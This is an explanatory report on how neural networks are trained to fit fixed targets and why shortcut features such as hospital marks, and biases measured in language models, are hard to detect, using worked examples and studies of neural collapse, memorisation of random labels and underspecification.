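# How neural networks fit fixed targets, and why hidden bias in the learned mapping is hard to find

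## What a network is trained to do, and what bias means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every point in a photograph, and outputs another list, such as one score for "cat" and one for "dog". Engineers collect examples, attach an answer to each, and run a procedure called training, which changes the settings until the network's outputs come close to the answers. They do not write the rule that connects inputs to outputs themselves. Networks made this way analyse medical scans, translate text and, as large language models, produce chatbot replies.

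An answer such as "this patient has pneumonia" gives the result for one X-ray but not the reason. The network can use anything in the image that tends to go along with pneumonia to reach that answer, such as a cloudy patch in the lung or a label that one hospital's technicians leave in the corner. If the label predicts pneumonia well enough, the network can pass its tests while depending on the label instead of signs of disease. This is hard to detect because the network often has millions of settings, with no names to show what each one does.

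### Layers, weights and representations

A network does its arithmetic in stages called layers. Each layer consists of many small units, called neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ and constant $b$, a common version is

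$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

so the neuron puts out the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 3 and 2, and has weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1. The sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the neuron puts out 0.5. With a constant of 0 the sum would be −0.5 and the output zero. The weights and constants are the adjustable settings. They stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended.

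The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and the full list of them is the layer's representation of that input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Near the output they added a layer of 15 neurons to get a much shorter representation of each image. Nobody chose what those 15 numbers would stand for. In a network like this, one number might rise with cloudiness in the lower lung and another with a hospital's label, or a single number might mix the two.

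A feature, by contrast, is a property of the input itself, such as an object's shape or a tag in the corner, and exists whether or not any layer responds to it.

### Fixed targets

The answer attached to a training input is its fixed target. Training adjusts the network to fit this answer, which stays the same.

The form of the target depends on the task. For a network that sorts images, the target is a class label, such as "diseased" or "healthy", which programmers usually write as 1 or 0. For a network that estimates a quantity, it is a number, such as the price at which a house sold. For a language model, it is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "The nurse checked the patient's", the target might be "pulse", because the writer used that word next. Nobody has to label these targets by hand, because the text already contains them. Companies usually train a chatbot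 further after this stage, partly by rewarding outputs that human or automated raters score highly, and this later training may not have a single fixed answer for each input.

A fixed target can be wrong. To get labels for the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the pneumonia researchers labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and used them to build a text-reading program that labelled the rest. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the same study, describes a test of that program on 122 of the reports. The program missed 7 of the 41 that human readers had marked positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. It also counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The target therefore meant something like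 "the report raises pneumonia", not quite "the patient has pneumonia", and training cannot correct the difference.

### The loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how far an output is from its target. That measure is the loss, and lower is better. When the target is a number, a common loss is the squared difference: an estimate of 52 against a target of 60 costs 8² = 64. When the target is a label or a word, the network puts out probabilities, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that it gave to the right answer:

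$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is 0.22 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, 1.61 when the probability is 0.2, and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

The loss depends only on the network's output and the target, so a network that outputs 0.8 because of a cloudy lung has the same loss as one that outputs 0.8 because of a label in the corner of the image.

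The weights start out random, or engineers copy them from a network that has already learned another task. Zech and colleagues started from weights that earlier training had fitted to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight there is a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and each step moves the weight the opposite way:

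$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \eta \times \text{gradient}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 3, the weight goes down by 0.03. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, describes how this works in practice. The computer takes a few examples, averages their gradients, adjusts the weights, and repeats with another few until the average loss stops falling. This is called stochastic gradient descent because a few examples give only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole set.

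Neurons in the middle of a network have no targets of their own. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, Rumelhart et al. (1986) popularized a way to pass the error back through the layers so that every weight gets a gradient. They reported that the inner neurons came to represent important features of the task.

### The held-out test

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since a large network may have memorised the examples it was trained on. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure performance on those. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from two of their hospital systems into training, 10% into a set for tuning choices such as when to stop, and 20% into the final test. They split by patient, not by image, so that two X-rays of one person could not end up in different sets.

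A held-out test in this sense uses new examples from the same source as the training data. It exposes memorisation well. But as the same researchers point out, using it to predict performance in other places assumes that the test images resemble the images found there. If the training data have a quirk, a random sample set aside from them has it too.

### What "bias" means

Engineers call the constant $b$ inside a neuron its bias. It shifts a sum up or down and has nothing to do with prejudice or error. The rest of this report does not use the word in this sense.

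In discussions of hidden factors, bias means a systematic shift in outputs caused by a feature that should not matter. The shift is systematic if it leans one way over many inputs, unlike random mistakes, and the feature causes it if changing only that feature changes the output. For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, approve or reject loan applications. They compared versions of each application that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often.

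Whether a feature "should not matter" depends on what the task is for, which can't be determined from the weights. Arcuschin and colleagues count any systematic preference as a bias, whether or not the feature should matter, and treat its appropriateness as a question of context. One of their results shows why this definition is reasonable for a search tool. In a hiring task, the model QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points. Better Spanish is a qualification for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers, but for many other jobs it is irrelevant or a stand-in for ethnicity.

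Judging that a network discriminates unfairly is different from finding that it is biased, because the judgement depends on premises about people's rights and interests that can't be obtained by measuring outputs. Either can occur without the other. A diagnosis that shifts with a hospital's label is biased even if no social group is worse off. An insurer's network may use age, which is relevant to the risk, and people may still object that charging by age is unfair. In the loan case, the 3.7 points are a measured shift, and anyone who calls that shift unfair, or a welcome correction, has to argue for it separately.

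### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how an ordinary test can miss this kind of bias. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. Hospital A treats much sicker patients than hospital B, and each hospital prints its own mark in the corner of its images.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Both | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |

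The appearance of the lungs is the core feature, because it is related to the answer in the way the task intends. The mark is a spurious feature, because it correlates with the answer in these data but not for a reason the task intends. A spurious feature that a trained network relies on is called a shortcut.

In the extreme case, a network responds only to the mark and can give only two scores. Its loss is lowest when it gives 0.40 to every image from A and 0.05 to every image from B, which are the two disease rates. The average cross-entropy loss is then 0.436. A network that ignored the image and gave everyone the overall rate of 0.225 would have a loss of 0.533. The mark alone therefore lowers the loss by almost a fifth, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

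If a clinic flags every image that scores above 0.2, it flags all of A and none of B, regardless of what the lungs look like. This catches 400 of the 450 diseased cases (a sensitivity of 0.889) and clears 950 of the 1,550 healthy ones (a specificity of 0.613).

Researchers often summarize the performance of a network like this by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ties usually count as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

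Counting pairs of patients gives the mark-reading network's AUC. There are 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. In 400 × 950 = 380,000 of these pairs, the diseased patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the network ranks them correctly. In 50 × 600 = 30,000, the diseased patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, and the network ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 287,500, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or about 0.75.

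Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUC of any predictor with only two values can be calculated more simply, as the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here that is (0.889 + 0.613) / 2, or 0.75. He also warns that much of such a figure can come from the half-credit for ties. Without it, the AUC is sensitivity times specificity, here 0.545. Most of the statistical software he checked gives the half-credit, and the 0.75 includes it too.

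Within each hospital, all patients have the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The network therefore can't help a doctor at A tell which of her own patients are ill.

The held-out test does not reveal this. A representative fifth of the images would contain 200 from A, 80 of them diseased, and 200 from B, 10 of them diseased. The proportions are the same as before, so the AUC is again 0.75. A network that ignored the mark and read lungs moderately well could also get 0.75, so the AUC would not distinguish the two networks. An effect this large is plausible, since Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on real images from two hospital systems by ranking them on hospital alone.

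Using the mark raises the network's score on the pooled held-out test, so that test doesn't reveal the problem. Someone who already suspected the mark, and had a record of where each image came from, could score each hospital separately and find the 0.5. The result is this clear only because the network relies on the mark alone. A network that also had some skill at reading lungs would score well above 0.5 within each hospital, and the only hint would be the gap between those scores and the pooled one.

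## How training reshapes representations to fit fixed targets

For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the gradient calculation starts at the output with the predicted probabilities minus the target and works backwards through the layers. Every representation inside the network changes as a result.

### The error at the output

The last layer computes one score for each class, and a score can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

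$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the second class is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.42.

To see how the loss responds to each score, write it out with $c$ for the correct class:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

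The first term changes only with the correct class's score, at a rate of −1. The second term changes with every score, and its rate of change for $z_k$ works out to exactly $p_k$. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

In the example, the gradient is (0.66, 0.24 − 1, 0.10), or (0.66, −0.76, 0.10). Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the second and lowers the other two. It lowers the first much more than the third because the network gave the first class a probability of 0.66 and the third only 0.10. Once the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, all three components of the gradient are near zero and the example has almost no further effect on the weights.

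### How the error moves a representation

The network can't change its scores directly. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden representation $h$, so (leaving out the constants) $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. The error therefore has two effects. It changes the last layer's weights, and it passes back through them to give a gradient for $h$ itself:

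$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k = -(1-p_c)\,w_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, w_k$$

*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the two parts of this formula as a pull and a push. A gradient descent step pulls the representation toward the weights of its own class and pushes it away from the weights of the other classes.

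Suppose that $h$ is (1, 1) and the three classes have weights (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0). These give the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from before. The gradient for $h$ is then

$$0.66 \times (2, 0) - 0.76 \times (0, 1) + 0.10 \times (0.1, 0) = (1.33, -0.76)$$

A step half that size in the opposite direction would move $h$ from (1, 1) to about (0.34, 1.38). With the last layer's weights unchanged, the probability of the correct class would rise from 0.24 to 0.57.

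Training changes $h$ by changing the earlier weights that produce it. When a neuron in $h$ is active, the gradient for each weight feeding it is the neuron's gradient times the input to that weight. If the input is 0.8 and the neuron's gradient is 1.33, the weight's gradient is 1.06, and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight by about 0.011. If the input is zero, the weight doesn't change. A neuron whose sum is negative passes no gradient back. The same multiplication repeats in each earlier layer, down to the input.

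A hospital's mark can get into a network in this way. In the earlier example of 2,000 X-rays from hospitals A and B, there are two classes, so a single score for "diseased" is enough, and its gradient is again $p - y$. Suppose one input to that score is 1 when an image carries A's mark and 0 when it doesn't, and the network initially gives every image the overall disease rate, 0.225. Over A's 1,000 images, 400 of them diseased, $p - y$ adds up to 225 − 400 = −175. The images from B add nothing to the gradient for the mark's weight because their input is 0. That gradient is therefore negative, so gradient descent raises the weight. If nothing else in the network distinguished the images, the weight would settle once the average output for A reached 0.40. The calculation doesn't depend on why the mark goes with disease, and features of the lungs get their gradients in the same way. How much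 the network comes to rely on each of several features that fit equally well is a separate question.

### What a hidden layer can erase

The exclusive-or problem is a standard small example of why hidden layers are useful. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

No weighted sum of the inputs can fit these targets. If the output were $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) would add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so would the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). But the targets add up to 0 for one pair and 2 for the other.

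Two hidden neurons solve the problem. Write $\text{ReLU}(s)$ for $\max(0, s)$, and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) now have the same hidden representation, (1,0). Later layers receive only $h_1$ and $h_2$, so they can't tell the two inputs apart. The target is the same for both, so losing this distinction doesn't increase the error.

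A network could equally well keep it. Let $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, with an output of $h_1 + h_2$. This network also fits all four targets exactly:

| Input | Target | Hidden representation, adding network | Hidden representation, subtracting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1,0) | (0,1) |
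| (1,1) | 0 | (2,1) | (0,0) |

The subtracting network preserves which input was on but loses the difference between "both off" and "both on", which the adding network preserves. Someone who knew only the targets and outputs could not tell which of these differences a network's representations preserved. A network that fits its targets must represent inputs with different targets differently, since otherwise their outputs would be the same. It can represent inputs that share a target either identically or differently.

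### Neural collapse

Large image classifiers tend to erase a lot of information if they are trained for long enough. Engineers often keep training a network after it classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the probabilities it gives the correct labels get closer to 1. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured four changes in the last hidden layer during this period, which they called neural collapse.

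To state the four properties exactly, let $h_{i,c}$ be the last hidden representation of training image $i$ in class $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the average representation for that class, and let $\mu_G$ be the average over all the images. There are $C$ classes, and an arrow means that a quantity approaches a value as training continues.

The representations within each class draw together until they are all close to their class average. In terms of the covariance matrix that measures the spread within classes,

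$$\Sigma_W = \text{average of } (h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top \to 0$$

Meanwhile the class averages spread out evenly. Measured from the overall average, they approach equal lengths and equal angles:

$$\big|\,\|\mu_c - \mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'} - \mu_G\|\,\big| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\; \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

for every pair of different classes. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. With three classes the averages are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes each pair is about 96 degrees apart, the widest angle that ten classes can all have with one another.

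The last layer's weights also line up with the class averages. If $W$ is the matrix with the weights for each class as its rows, and $M$ is the matrix with the centred averages $\mu_c - \mu_G$ as its columns, then

$$\left\| \frac{W^\top}{\|W\|} - \frac{M}{\|M\|} \right\| \to 0$$

Finally, the network's decision becomes the same as picking the class with the nearest average:

$$\arg\max_c\, (w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c\, \|h - \mu_c\|$$

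where $b_c$ is the constant that the last layer adds to the score for class $c$.

Papyan and his co-authors tested this on seven image collections, from handwritten digits (MNIST) to ImageNet, with three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They trained 480 models, trying 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of collection and network and keeping the one with the best final test result. Training lasted 300 passes through the data for ImageNet and 350 for the others. They counted the final phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because some collections contain wrong labels that can prevent a perfect score. In all 21 combinations, the spread within classes shrank relative to the spread between them, and kept shrinking after the training errors had almost disappeared.

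Test accuracy usually improved over the same period, by a median of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in three of the 21 combinations, and the largest fall was DenseNet's on ImageNet, from 65.04% to 62.38%.

An average cosine near −1/(C − 1) is commonly used as evidence for the simplex, but it is weak evidence. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) points out that centred class averages always add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1) however they are arranged, so a measured value near that is not a sign of learning. Abrahao withdraws some of his own earlier claims for this reason. The objection does not apply to the 2020 results, because Papyan and colleagues measured how much the cosines varied from pair to pair and found that the variation shrank toward zero.

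This happens roughly because training pulls every image in a class toward the same list of weights, whatever else is in the image, and pushes it away from the lists for the other classes. Zhu, Ding and colleagues proved a precise version of this for a simplified model in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). They drop all the layers before the last one, let training move each representation freely, and add weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large values. If the classes are equal in size and the representation has more numbers than there are classes, the loss is lowest only at full collapse, and there is no other arrangement where gradient descent would normally get stuck.

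This model doesn't include the images themselves, so the proof applies equally to a network that reads lungs and one that reads marks. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments on real networks. Three training algorithms all produced collapse, but the resulting networks had noticeably different accuracy on new images. Many networks can place the training images in the same collapsed arrangement and still treat other images differently.

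### Fixing the last layer in advance

If the last layer always ends up as a simplex, engineers could fix it as one before training. Zhu and colleagues tried this with ResNets on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained only the earlier layers and the last layer's constants. These networks matched the training and test accuracy of networks trained normally, and one version scored about 95% on the CIFAR-10 test images. In a separate experiment, they trained all the weights but cut the last representation to 10 numbers, one for each class, again without losing accuracy.

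Yang and colleagues also got comparable accuracy with a fixed simplex on CIFAR-10 when every class had the same number of images. With cross-entropy, however, the method failed when the smallest class had only 1/200 as many images as the largest. It worked better with a loss that only pulls features toward their class's target. Averaged over several unbalanced datasets, the fixed simplex with this loss beat ordinary training by 2.0 percentage points with ResNet and 1.1 with DenseNet.

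One reason to fix the last layer is that rare classes can become hard to tell apart when it is free to learn. The gradient for a class's weights adds up a pull from the images in that class and a push from all the others. A rare class has few images of its own, so the push dominates. Two rare classes are pushed by almost the same images, so their weights can become nearly identical. The evenly spaced simplex is therefore typical only of training on balanced data, and medical data are often far from balanced.

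In the fixed-layer experiments, the engineers chose the last layer's weights before the network had processed any images, so those weights can't contain information about what an airplane looks like. The earlier layers did all the learning about images. Someone looking for hidden factors could learn from the last layer's weights alone how many classes there are and how far apart they are, but not which features of the image put an example into one class or another.

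### What full collapse would leave behind

Full collapse would remove all information except the class from the last hidden layer. All the diseased training images would share one representation, and all the healthy ones would share another. In the two-hospital data, someone who had only these representations could still guess the hospital somewhat better than chance, because disease is more common at A. Guessing A for every diseased image and B for every healthy one would be right for 400 + 950 = 1,350 of the 2,000 images, or 67.5%. The diagnosis alone would allow the same guesses, and the representations would contain no other trace of the mark.

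Even then, an earlier layer could have used the mark to determine which of the two points an image should go to, and the last layer would look the same whether or not it had.

Full collapse is also a limit that a real network may never reach, because training stops after a finite number of steps. The formulas cover only the training images, so a new image can land between the class averages or off to one side. They apply to the last hidden layer, and earlier layers collapse less. The simplified proof lets each representation move independently, but in a real network similar images pass through the same weights and tend to get similar representations. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five for training and found that the original classes still formed separate clusters within the merged ones, even after 1,000 passes through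 the data.

### Collapse in language models

It is less clear how this applies to language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens. Two preprints from 2026 address the question, one with small artificial languages and the other with pretrained models.

Language models clearly represent similarities in meaning between passages of text. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that this conflicts with the theory of neural collapse. Long passages almost never repeat, so each one appears in the training data with a single next token. Under the theory, training on targets like these should end with representations that reflect only the target, not how similar the passages are in meaning.

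The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three invented languages in which they knew every relevant similarity. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identity number, a shade of a color and a variety of a shape. For example, the input "768 dark-red small-circle" has the target "red-circle". There are 800 inputs and eight targets. Under the loss, "red-circle" is no closer to "red-square" than to "blue-star".

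They then compared the similarity of the last-layer representations for every pair of inputs with two predictions. In the first, similarity depends on how many attributes the two inputs share. In the second, it depends only on whether they have the same target. After around 30 passes through the data, the representations matched the shared-attribute prediction very well, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, that match had weakened and the representations had moved toward the target-only prediction. The largest models showed both effects most strongly.

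A much simpler model without attention or depth behaved the same way, which helps explain the early phase. In that model, a representation is the sum of one vector per input token, rescaled to a fixed length. Two inputs that contain "dark-red" share part of their sum, so a training step on one also moves the other's representation. The similarity comes from the inputs and the shared weights, not from the targets. Training takes much longer to separate the inputs completely.

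The collapse was less complete in the other two languages. In one, where some word categories were much more common than others, the representations still had some structure at the end. In the other, which had nested grammar, the narrower networks kept more of the shared categories than the wide ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that similarities in meaning could remain visible in earlier layers after they had faded near the output. They caution that all their models saw the same data many times, whereas companies usually train language models on mostly fresh text. Their results show that collapse can happen in a transformer with enough capacity and training time, but not that it happens in ordinary language-model training.

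Abrahao measured 14 pretrained language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and found nothing close to collapse. He ran Wikipedia text through each model and grouped the representations in the next-to-last layer by the token that came next. In a collapsed model, all the representations that came before the word "pulse" would be nearly the same. But differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the total variance in 13 of the models, and 69% in GPT-2 XL, which he treats as a degenerate case. Model size made no consistent difference, but the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to today's biggest systems.

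There are good reasons to expect this. "Pulse" can follow both "The nurse checked the patient's" and "The drummer kept a steady", but the other likely words differ ("chart" for the first, "beat" for the second). A model needs to represent the two contexts differently to give good probabilities for both. A simplex is also geometrically impossible when there are many more classes than numbers in the representation, as Zhu and colleagues note. Abrahao's larger samples had 12 to 34 times as many kinds of token as numbers in the representation.

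Abrahao offers a mathematical argument as well. Take a category that contains just two tokens. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability that the model gives to one of them when choosing between the two, let $I$ be the amount of information that the context provides about this choice, and let $R$ be an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' weights in the last layer. He proves that the spread $D$ of the representations in the category satisfies

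$$D \;\geq\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\; I$$

For instance, with $\bar q = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $I = 0.2$, the spread must be at least 0.2. If the context matters to the choice at all, the representations can't all be the same.

This inequality does not fully support the paper's title. It rules out a single shared representation for both tokens, but it would allow every context before one token to collapse to one point and every context before the other to collapse to a second point, as in neural collapse. It therefore does not explain the 79% to 91%, which is variation between contexts that have the same next token. Abrahao's measurements fit this reading. The spread between the averages of different tokens in a category rose with the information $I$, while the spread around each token's average showed no consistent relationship with it. These measurements support his case better than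 the inequality does, since he has proved it only for pairs of tokens and leaves larger categories as a conjecture.

He also followed the Pythia models, which are trained on real text, through training. The share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by mid-training. In the artificial languages, the share also rose early and then declined steadily, but in four of the six Pythia model sizes it later partly recovered, growing by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

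### Fitting targets that mean nothing

An image classifier can fit its training targets perfectly, with its classes neatly separated in the last layer, without having found any rule behind the targets. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset with one chosen at random, then trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings.

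A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on random labels. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same as random guessing with ten classes. The same network trained in the same way on the true labels also reached 100% training accuracy, but scored 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy was identical even though only the network trained on true labels had learned something about photographs that carried over to new ones.

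This worked because the targets stayed fixed. The loss fell slowly at first because the random labels had no consistent pattern for the network to follow. But each image kept the same random label on every pass, so after several passes the network began to fit the labels, and from then on it improved quickly. If the researchers had drawn new labels on every pass, the network would have had nothing to memorize.

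The networks could also fit labels for images made of random pixels, and they began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images are easier to tell apart than photographs of similar things. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the training labels right. With weight decay turned on, another network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels, but Inception and simpler networks still fit them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any set of labels for $n$ different examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

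Neural collapse also occurs when the labels are meaningless. Zhu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 completely random labels and found that networks large enough to memorize them still collapsed, with the last-layer features of each arbitrary group of images gathered at their own point. Collapse is therefore a sign that a network has fitted its targets closely, whether or not those targets mean anything.

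The test score of 9.78% shows pure memorization, but a mixture of memorization and learning is harder to identify. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the real pattern in the remaining labels and memorized the random ones.

The same could happen with the hospital's mark. The mark alone gives the right answer for 1,350 of the 2,000 training images, and a large enough network could memorize the other 650. It would then have 100% training accuracy but could still rely on the mark for new images from the same two hospitals.

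## Why many mappings fit the same targets, and which one training favours

A network that uses the lungs and a network that relies mostly on hospital marks can both fit every target in the X-ray data. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights, the network's architecture, and how easily the network can extract each feature from the image.

### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

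The same problem arises in much simpler models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of forecasting an epidemic. In the first weeks, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow by 0.3 a day, both $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ fit the counts. But in the standard model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. Forecasts that matched the early data equally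 well could have peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different mappings that do about equally well on a held-out test. Large networks are especially prone to this because they often have more weights than training examples, like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

The Rashomon set is the collection of all these near-equal mappings. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, define it with a tolerance $\epsilon$. If $\mathcal{H}$ is everything that a given type of model can compute, $L$ is the loss and $f_0$ is the best model found, then

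$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{H} : L(f) \le L(f_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

If the best loss is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.01, every mapping with a loss of 0.31 or less is in the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a killing conflict. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers sample it, usually by retraining the same network with small changes.

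Some shortcuts are necessary for the best possible score, so they don't come from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so a network needs the ink to get the best score. The hospital's mark is similar if the lungs alone leave some doubt about the diagnosis. Any well-trained network should then have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a network could get the best score from the core features alone, but other ways would work equally well. Retraining helps to tell these cases apart, since a defect needed for the best score should appear in every copy.

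### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in several practical systems. They trained each system repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which is the number used to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, then ran stress tests, which measure performance under a specific change that matters in practice.

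The image classification experiment used 50 copies of a ResNet-50 network, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which distorts the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
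| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the distorted ones. The spread in scores on ObjectNet was much smaller, but the copies still often disagreed on individual images. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of the ordinary test images.

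A larger network with far more training data had the same problem. The researchers made 30 copies of a Big Transfer model, varying the seed and how they drew the starting weights for the final stage of training. The copies averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The language experiments bear more directly on social bias. The team trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then trained each version 20 more times on a specific task, producing 100 models. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability that it referred to someone in a given occupation, and compared this with the share of women in that occupation in the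 United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the models differed only in their random seeds. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with the correlation, so a model doesn't need to rely heavily on gender stereotypes to do well on these tasks.

The medical results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the difference was unlikely to be sampling noise (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. This was hard to explain by chance for only one type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

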